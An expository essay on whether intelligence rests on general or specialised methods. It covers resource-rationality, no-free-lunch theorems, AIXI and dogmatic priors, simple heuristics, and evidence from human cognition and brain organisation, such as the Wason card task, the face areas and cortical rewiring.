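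But those processes are also limited and are not guaranteed to find the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and relax their definition, so that a mind has to do well only given the information that it and its ancestors could have obtained. They also expect people to use heuristics for choosing heuristics, since storing a different method for every situation and selecting among them would take too much memory and computation. How close the result comes to the optimum therefore has to be measured, as it was in the planning tasks.

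### When approximation is as hard as the exact answer

Many cognitive scientists answer worries about intractability by saying that the brain only approximates Bayesian reasoning. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), argue that this isn't enough, because approximating can be as hard as computing the exact answer.

A doctor looking for the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms has over a billion combinations to compare if there are 30 possible conditions, each present or absent. Finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one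 is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

Yet approximate methods often work well in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these methods work on a restricted set of problems, whose structure makes them easy. If each of the doctor's 30 conditions depended directly only on the one before it, a program could find the best combination in little more than a hundred small steps by working along the chain. The exact answer would then take little computation too, because the problem's structure makes it manageable, as with the switches and lamps.

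In the sampling example, then, taking one sample is an efficient use of computation only if the beliefs have a structure that makes sampling easy. Kwisthout and colleagues ask modellers to state which restrictions they assume and to prove that these make the calculation manageable, but they don't conclude that Bayesian models of the mind are wrong. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues suggest that rational explanations can meet this requirement while describing people as behaving "as if" they were solving the problem rationally.

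Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, finds problems with three possible meanings of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by performing another. *The Bayesian Brain and Predictive Processing* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) argues against predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. It relies on a 2020 proof by Kwisthout and Iris van Rooij that each of the theory's main steps is intractable in general. Like the hardness results for planning, this proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how hard the brain's actual problems are.

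### Costs that fit any behaviour

A theorist who can freely choose how much time to assume thinking and acting take can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the bridge and tunnel example, with no penalty for mistakes, the best number of samples depends on the ratio of acting time to sampling time. It is zero below a ratio of about 6, one from about 6 to 34, and three from about 34 to 55. Someone who saw a driver take three samples could assume a ratio of 40 and call the driver perfectly rational.

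Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must have evidence for their assumptions about how much time and effort a task takes, or test them. An experimenter could measure how long a sample takes, or change how long acting takes and see whether people adjust. The bet-choosing strategy passed a test of this kind, because the theory predicted it before anyone had seen people use it.

A weaker defence appeals to evolution. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that limited capacity alone doesn't explain many ordinary failures of memory. Lieder and Griffiths agreed, but suggested that human memory may be better suited to the problems of our evolutionary past, such as navigation and social life, than to ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it gives theorists another assumption to adjust, and past environments are harder to measure than reaction times.

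Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns against confusing a method for generating hypotheses with the claim that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths say they intend only the method, and that its successes show it is useful but don't prove the claim. They also acknowledge that researchers may tend to publish analyses in which people appear roughly rational and leave the failures unpublished. They have seen no evidence of this but consider it plausible.

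## When a general method beats one fitted to its surroundings

The three views of intelligence differ first on whether one method can do well on many unrelated problems. People who doubt it often cite the no free lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. According to the theorem, if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average.

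### A proof with three inputs

Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A is 0 and B is 1, only the labellings 010 and 011 fit. They disagree about C, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels the learner might see, so every learner is right for exactly four of the eight labellings.

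This includes learners that seem absurd. When A and B have the same label, a conformist predicts that C has it too, and a contrarian predicts the opposite. When A and B differ, both predict 0. Both score four out of eight.

More inputs don't help the learner predict unseen labels, because however many labels it has seen, exactly half of the labellings that fit them give a 0 to any particular unseen input. The theorem counts only predictions about unseen inputs, because a learner can get the others right by memorising their labels.

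The No Free Lunch theorem for search covers methods that look for the best value of an unknown function, as a hiker in fog might look for the highest point. On average over all possible landscapes, a hiker who prefers to walk uphill finds high ground no sooner than one who prefers to walk downhill. Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that testing a learner only on inputs it has not seen corresponds to considering only searchers who never revisit a spot.

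### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that definitions of AGI covering every computable task are unachievable, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. It adds that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem. The paper also restates the theorem in terms of energy. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.

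The argument about energy is separate from the no free lunch theorem, which concerns missing information. The theorem applies even to a learner with unlimited energy, since no amount of thinking would reveal C's label. The energy argument also assumes that tasks get roughly equal shares. A system could instead give half its energy to the most important task, a quarter to the next and so on, much as Levin search divides its time among programs. Rare tasks would then get very little, which is a reason for some specialisation.

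The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. A learner designed for one labelling also scores four out of eight overall. It has an advantage only if its designer knows something about which labellings will come up.

Another version of the theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, suits Goldfeder and colleagues better because it involves no average. For every learner, there is some task on which it probably does badly although another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it does not rule out one that is good at all the tasks anyone is likely to meet.

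### Most possible problems have no pattern

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter object to treating all problems as equally likely. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow. This seemingly neutral assumption amounts to near certainty that the world has no pattern. For example, 100 inputs have 2^100 possible binary labellings, and fewer than one in a million of these can be described in fewer than 80 bits.

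The result of the three-input example changes if simple labellings are more likely. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The conformist is then right with probability 2/3 and the contrarian with probability 1/3. The difference comes entirely from cases where A and B agree. When they differ, the two remaining labellings are equally likely, so neither predictor has an advantage, as before.

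Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats guessing when the probabilities come from Solomonoff's prior. Their proof uses a learner that predicts 1 if every label so far has been 1. "Always 1" has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are, while the probability of any particular exception shrinks towards zero. They call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage could be tiny.

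They also give a more useful result about a learner that adopts the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. If the true labelling takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner sees a random 5 per cent of a million labels, it gets at most about 4 per cent of the rest wrong. The choice of examples matters. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and the label is the string's first bit. A learner shown only the first eight strings and their labels concludes that the label is always 0 and gets the other eight wrong. This kind of learner is also incomputable, because no program can always find the simplest labelling.

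For a finite set of equally likely functions, the no-free-lunch theorem for search applies exactly when the set includes every rearrangement of each function's values, as Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Only then do all search methods perform equally well. Real landscapes don't form such a set. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would put peaks next to valley floors at random, and the result would no longer look like mountains. Igel and Toussaint think sets that meet the condition are unlikely in practice. For functions of a continuous quantity, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem holds only in a few extreme cases.

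These results leave open how much structure real problems share. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for such structure by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets. For most data sets, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took far fewer bits than random labels would.

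They also took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per entry. A network designed for photographs learned to classify these pictures well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. This is good evidence that a preference for simple patterns is useful even on problems very different from the one a network was designed for. They did not test whether the network could match a method designed for tables.

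Goldblum and colleagues argue that even the choice among specialised methods can be automatic. Suppose an engineer tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. With 99 per cent probability, that model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. Selecting a specialised method therefore takes surprisingly little data. But training all 100 million models would take an enormous amount of computation, and Goldblum and colleagues describe the procedure as impractical.

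### Simple on which machine?

The reply to the no free lunch theorem depends on a preference for simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the universal machine. Some universal machines have very short programs for 001 and 110. If program length on such a machine determines the probabilities, and those two labellings get 1/4 each, the contrarian is right with probability 2/3 and the conformist with probability 1/3.

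Under the invariance theorem, a string's complexity on two universal machines differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, one can build a second machine from an ordinary universal machine and a patternless string s of a million bits. The second machine prints s if its program starts with a 0; otherwise it skips the first bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It is also universal, but it reduces the complexity of s from about a million bits to one and adds at most one bit to the complexity of any other string. The theorem still holds with a constant of about a million bits, but it gives no useful information about strings shorter than that.

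Solomonoff induction's predictions still converge if the reference machine is poorly chosen. A poor choice can lengthen the program for the true source, which raises the upper bound on the total error and could seriously delay a real learner.

### An agent that never explores

AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter show with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and imagine a world where, as long as the agent follows that policy, everything behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior would predict. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero permanently.

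The dogmatic prior gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is small. It is still a universal prior, because every computable world has some weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out 99 per cent sure it is in the punishing world. As long as it obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its belief does not change.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so disobeying the policy is worth at most about 0.01 × 1, and the agent will obey as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to this policy and so does worse than someone tossing a coin, who would get about half the bits right.

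The machine that produces this prior can be fairly similar to an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need to be only about 7 bits longer on the dogmatic one. For a predictor, this would raise the upper bound on total squared error by less than 3. The same change can ruin an agent, because an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicts.

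A very short-sighted agent is immune because it gives no weight to rewards after the next one. Leike and Hutter also mention an exception for far-sighted agents that consider only worlds in which no mistake is permanent. AIXI considers every computable world, so this exception doesn't cover it.

Using only natural universal machines doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Requiring short translations to and from some reference machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose that machine.

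### What remains of AIXI's optimality

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg listed AIXI's Pareto optimality among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the environments include all computable ones, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

For the proof, suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. The two must then choose different actions after some shared history. We can construct a second environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the policy's next action, and 0 at every later step if it doesn't. This environment is computable because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The rival does worse in it, so the rival is not at least as good as the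 policy in every environment. For example, some computable environment rewards a chess player for resigning on the first move.

AIXI still has the highest average reward under its own prior, but that is true by definition. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as badly as possible when judged under an ordinary prior, and any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets a nearly perfect score under some universal prior. The table shows how AIXI does by each standard.

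| Standard | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy |
| Highest average reward under a universal prior | AIXI, if the prior is its own |
| Eventually acting almost as well as possible in every computable environment | No deterministic agent |
| The same, but on average over time | BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration, but not AIXI |

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, meets its standard whichever universal machine is used. To do so, it has to try actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely damaging or dangerous.

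AIXI also keeps one guarantee, that it will learn to predict accurately how much reward its own behaviour will bring, though not what it could earn by behaving differently. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that it may still serve as a gold standard. The continuum of machine intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe therefore ends at a different agent for each universal machine, and some of those agents do nothing. An agent needs reasonable starting beliefs about which experiments are safe. This supports the idea that a successful mind must fit its surroundings, although the fit could lie in a few starting beliefs rather than in a large collection of methods.

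### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

Incomputable ideals like Solomonoff induction have short definitions. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no computable predictor is both nearly as powerful and just as short. In his definition, a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

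The proof reuses the sequence that defeats a computable predictor by always doing the opposite of what it predicts. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse each prediction. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instruction takes 50, the predictor is wrong about every bit of a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long itself. Sterkenburg recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of induction, to which Legg added the tracking of program lengths.

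The result holds even with unlimited time and data, and for measures of complexity that include running time. Legg adds that, beyond a certain complexity, no given system of axioms can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist.

This supports the specialised view less strongly than it first appears to. It rules out a short computable formula for general intelligence, but a complicated predictor need not be a collection of specialised methods. Legg describes a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to n bits and is only slightly longer than n bits itself. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. A built-in count of how many of these programs go on printing forever determines how long it waits for slow ones. That count makes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and the rest is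 one general search procedure.

Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. A predictor that always outputs 0 eventually gets everything right on a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. A slightly better predictor can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular the repeated part is. A predictor has to be complicated only if it must learn all sequences up to a given complexity, including the one designed to defeat it, which nature may never produce.

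Legg's theorem is also compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. A simple learning procedure can use a large amount of data to train a network with billions of parameters. The trained network can be a very complex predictor, although nobody wrote its contents by hand. The theorem is therefore good evidence against a short universal predictor, but only weak evidence that a capable mind needs many separate methods.

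### One cue against many

In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein measured how well simple specialised rules compete with more flexible methods. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects ranging from dropout rates in Chicago high schools to the fertility of fish. The task was always to say which of two things ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate.

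Take-the-best ranks cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer when it distinguished between the two options. If low attendance distinguished between 40 pairs of schools and pointed to the right one in 32, its score is 80 per cent. The rule checks the highest-ranked cue first. If the two schools differ on that cue, the rule uses it alone to decide, and if not, it moves on to the next. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, instead gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues.

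Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein fitted each method to half the items in a data set and tested it on the other half. Their comparison included two other simple rules. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, and the minimalist rule works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
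|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression described the data it was fitted to best, but take-the-best was three percentage points better at prediction. The comparison put regression at some disadvantage because it reduced numerical cues to yes or no, which discarded information that regression could have used.

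Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's expected squared error into bias, variance and unavoidable noise:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average answer, over many possible samples of data, is from the truth. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to another. A flexible method has little bias, but with few examples it has high variance because it also fits chance patterns in the data.

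Suppose the best weight for a cue is 1.5. A rule of thumb always uses 1, so its squared error is 0.25 however much data there is. An estimate from n examples is right on average but has a variance of 10/n. A compromise starts at 1 and moves part of the way towards the estimate. The table shows the expected squared error of each, excluding noise.

| Examples | Rule of thumb | Estimate from data | Best compromise |
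|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The rule of thumb beats the estimate with fewer than 40 examples and loses with more. Take-the-best similarly ignores how the cues are related, which biases it but makes it less sensitive to chance patterns in a small sample. The bias can be small when take-the-best suits the data. If the correct weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1, the first cue outweighs the other two together, and take-the-best makes the same choices as the correct weighted sum.

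The best compromise beats both alternatives in every row. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found the same pattern with real heuristics in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). They proved that take-the-best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian methods with infinitely strong priors, which prevent the data from changing certain assumptions. Weakening the prior produces a continuous range of methods, with a heuristic at one end and ordinary regression at the other. Methods between them performed best in all their simulations.

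They conclude that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly right for the environment, and that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. Goldblum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They fitted a complicated curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms, and it did at least as well as a simple curve when data was scarce and as a complicated curve without the penalty when data was plentiful. In both cases, a flexible method with a mild preference for certain solutions could match or beat a rigid specialist while still being able to handle a wider range of problems.

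Parpart, Jones and Love deliberately excluded the effort of making a decision from their comparison. Take-the-best used fewer than a third as many cues as regression. If each cue takes a minute to look up, a decision takes about two and a half minutes with take-the-best and nearly eight with a method that weighs every cue.

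## Whether the human mind is one mechanism or many

The theorems about general and specialised methods allow for a mind with one mechanism or many. The human mind is the best-studied mind that can handle a very wide range of problems, so the brain's organisation is evidence about which kind works in practice.

If the mind is one general learner, people should reason equally well about any two subjects they know equally well. Damage to the learner should weaken every ability, and one patch of cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) should be able to take over another's function. If the mind is a collection of specialised methods, people should be better at solving problems their ancestors faced, and an injury should be able to remove one ability and spare the rest. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) draw a similar contrast in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution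 of human intelligence* between general-purpose operations that work the same way on any subject and strategies that natural selection has fitted to particular tasks.

The view that intelligence is the best use of limited computation predicts that the mind has both specialised and general mechanisms. A dedicated method for recognising people is worth the brain tissue if it saves time hundreds of times a day, but a slow general method is good enough for problems that come up once a year.

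### Cards and cheaters

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which ones must be turned over to check the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right. Nearly half chose A and 4, although the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

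Cosmides (1989), in *The Logic of Social Exchange*, gave Harvard students the same card puzzle about an imaginary tribe. Each card stood for one man, and one rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. Some students read that cassava was a rationed treat that men had to earn with a tattoo, so a man who ate it without one was cheating. Others read that men with tattoos lived in a different place and perhaps just ate what grew there. Each student also attempted an abstract problem and one about transport, a familiar subject. The table shows how many of the 24 students in each experiment chose the two logically correct cards.

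| Kind of rule | Experiment 1 (tribal laws) | Experiment 2 (private bargains) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, and someone could cheat on it | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar, but only a description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description about transport | 46% | 38% |

Familiarity can't easily explain this, because the students did better with a strange rule about cheating than with an ordinary one about transport.

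Cosmides ran two more experiments to test whether a social setting simply helps people to think logically. She reversed the rule, so that it read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". The logically correct choices were now the man with the tattoo and the man who wasn't eating cassava, neither of whom could have cheated. In the two experiments, 67 and 75 per cent of students instead chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Only one of the 48 students chose the logically correct pair. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) attribute such results to mechanisms that evolved specifically to handle exchanges of favours.

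Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) offer an explanation that needs no mechanism for catching cheaters. In their view, people hardly reason about the puzzle, and choose the cards that seem relevant to what the speaker meant. "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive" would usually make a listener think of expensive champagne. As a reply to "Let's buy some cheap champagne!", it denies that real champagne can be cheap, so the listener thinks of cheap real champagne, the combination that the rule excludes. A rule that people could cheat on also draws attention to the combination it forbids.

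If they are right, the puzzle should be easy whenever people hear the rule as a denial, even if nobody can cheat. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a test in which a prince boasts that his country has no economic problems and that anyone of working age there has a job. Seventy per cent of people correctly chose to check the citizen of working age and the citizen without a job. When the prince said instead that anyone over 65 was without a job, only 25 per cent chose correctly.

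Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. With the rule in force, 62 per cent of people chose the logically correct cards. When people were told that the rule had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had followed it anyway, 15 per cent chose the correct cards. This is weaker evidence against Cosmides than the prince's boast, since nobody can cheat on a lapsed rule. The boast is harder for her theory to explain because it involves no exchange.

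However, Sperber and Girotto also favour a specialised mechanism. They think people understand one another through a dedicated evolved module, so much of their dispute with Cosmides is about how wide the module is. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, appeal to a more general principle, that people choose the cards from which they expect to learn most. For example, a doctor who suspects a rare mushroom makes people ill would question people who ate it and people who are ill, and ignore the millions who feel fine. That corresponds to choosing A and 4, the usual wrong answer, which may therefore reflect a sensible habit applied in an unusual setting.

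A general learner can also come to reason better about some subjects than others through experience. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports this pattern in language models, which have no evolved module for detecting cheaters. But the models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have copied the pattern from us.

Some of the best evidence for a separate mechanism comes from R.M., a patient with a brain injury whom Valerie Stone and others described in 2002. He solved 70 per cent of problems about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of similar problems about cheating. People without brain injuries did about equally well on both. But R.M. is only one patient, and his injury affected several areas of his brain.

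The evidence that people have a separate mechanism for detecting cheating is mixed. In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, a second task that took up people's attention made them worse at reasoning with ordinary rules but not with rules about cheating, as one would expect if the mechanism were separate. But Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) found that people with higher general intelligence did better even with rules about cheating and danger.

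### What infants and chicks expect

Infants have had little time to learn, so psychologists study them to find out what knowledge is built in. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either one long rod or two short ones. The infants looked longer at the two short ones, as if they had expected a single object. Infants also seem to expect people to have goals. In 1998 Amanda Woodward let six-month-olds watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place. They showed no such preference when a rod replaced the hand.

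But infants can learn a lot in four months. In 1990 Alan Slater and others found that newborns who saw a similar display looked longer at the single rod, the reverse of what older infants do. Later experiments with a different kind of movement did find signs of the expectation in newborns.

In 2024 Justin Wood, Spelke and others raised newly hatched chicks in virtual worlds, which let the experimenters control everything the chicks saw. Objects in these worlds jumped from one place to another while out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and no normal movements, yet they still searched as if hidden objects stay where they are. An open-minded Bayesian learner would have changed its expectations after far fewer jumps. The result is strong evidence of a fixed, built-in assumption, at least in chicks. The assumption could still serve a general learner, because knowing that objects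 persist helps with finding food, avoiding predators and many other problems.

### Why video games are easy for people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults depend on what they already know. They built a game in which the player uses platforms and ladders to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They then made versions that looked different but had the same shortest route and reward. They recruited 120 people for each version and did not tell them the goal.

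| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else (for example, spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
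| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoys surround them | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, which took 20 minutes, things still fell downwards and the arrow keys worked normally. Changing only the direction of gravity, or only the keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes. Many people gave up on the hardest version, so 20 minutes may underestimate its difficulty.

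In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. A learning program needed about 4 million in both cases. Disguising things made little difference to the program unless similar things also stopped looking alike, in which case it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's vision network, which is built on the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

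Nobody is born knowing what keys and ladders do, so these experiments show that knowledge is valuable but not where it came from. The most important assumptions were that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look the same behave the same. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these assumptions before they learn what particular objects are for. Both are broad enough to help with almost any problem involving visible objects, so they could belong to a general learner with good starting beliefs.

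Such beliefs can also mislead. In another game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and earned almost four times as much.

### An area for faces

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and others found a small area on the underside of the brain that responded much more strongly to faces than to other objects. They found it in 12 of the 15 people they tested, in roughly the same place. Damage near this area can leave someone unable to recognise friends by sight but still able to recognise a chair or a cup.

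A brain area that specialises in faces could still be a product of learning. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and others reported that monkeys who never saw a face, because their keepers wore welding masks, did not develop the usual face areas but did develop areas for other things, such as hands. In people, Isabel Gauthier and others found in 2000 that the face area responded more strongly to birds in birdwatchers and to cars in car experts, though researchers still disagree about how much of the area's activity reflects expertise.

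But learning from pictures can't be the whole explanation. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and others scanned people who had been blind from birth while they felt small models of faces and other objects. Part of the same region responded most to the faces. The simplest account of both results is that early connections make this area well suited to handling faces, and experience then produces much of the specialisation. If so, the brain ends up with a specialised part, but the procedure that built it could be quite general.

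### A general factor from a hundred parts

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others that look unrelated, such as rotating shapes in the mind. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and explained it by a single general factor, g. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and found a general factor at the top of a hierarchy of abilities. In a varied set of tests, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

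This looks like evidence for one general mechanism, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 mechanisms, whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 mechanisms, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the largest factor will account for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 per cent, of the variation in scores. The factor is real and useful for prediction, but no single part of the mind corresponds to it.

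Another explanation, which Han van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, is that abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes arithmetic lessons easier to follow.

The general factor of intelligence, g, describes differences between people, not how one person thinks. Expensive cars tend to have better engines and better brakes, but engines and brakes are still separate mechanisms.

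Brain scans provide more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. John Duncan and others have identified a set of areas towards the front and top of the brain, called the multiple-demand network, that becomes more active when almost any task gets harder. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found this with seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading words. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and others reported that patients with more damage to this network did worse on tests of unfamiliar problems than their education and background would suggest, whereas damage to the brain's language areas had no such effect.

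The brain appears to contain both a widely used network and more specialised areas close by. The network might solve hard problems itself, or it might mainly maintain a goal and direct other areas. In that case, it would be a candidate for the less specialised part that Fodor thought any collection of modules would need.

### When cortex changes jobs

If each patch of cortex had its own built-in method, it should be unable to do another patch's job. Mriganka Sur and others tested this by operating on newborn ferrets. They removed the normal inputs to the hearing pathway on one side of the brain, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. Cells in the auditory cortex then responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar though less orderly map.

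The ferrets could use these signals. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur trained them to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when a light appeared where the normal side of the brain could detect it. When a light then appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. Auditory cortex can therefore learn to process visual signals, but the ferrets' vision on the rewired side was blurrier than normal.

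Similarly, the visual cortex of people who are blind from an early age responds when they read Braille. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and others described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although she could still identify objects by touch.

Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't do at a high level. Bats are far better at it, but some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and others scanned the brains of two of them and found that echoes activated their visual cortex.

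Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disagree with the usual interpretation of such cases. In *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023), they reviewed ten classic examples and argued that the brain strengthens weak abilities an area already had, rather than giving it a new function. Visual cortex, for example, may always receive some information about touch and sound. If so, the cortex is not completely interchangeable, but its areas are also less specialised from the start than their normal work suggests.

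### Skills that nobody evolved

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that evolution couldn't explain abstract intelligence because ancestral humans had no use for it. Pinker (2010) replies in *The cognitive niche* that intelligence evolved for a life that depended on knowledge and cooperation. He argues that people think about abstract subjects by reusing abilities for dealing with objects and with one another.

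Reading is a good test because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading area to have evolved. Yet readers have one, in much the same place whatever script they use. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and others scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better a person could read, the more strongly this area responded to written words. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and others scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The brain connections at five predicted where each child's reading area would be. As with faces, learning can produce a specialised area in a place that earlier connections make suitable.

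Advanced mathematics is even newer. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Dehaene played mathematical statements to 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. When the mathematicians judged whether the statements were true, they used brain areas that also respond to simple numbers, and made little use of language areas, in every branch tested, including algebra and geometry. The result fits Pinker's idea of reuse, although it doesn't explain how a feeling for small quantities becomes an understanding of topology.

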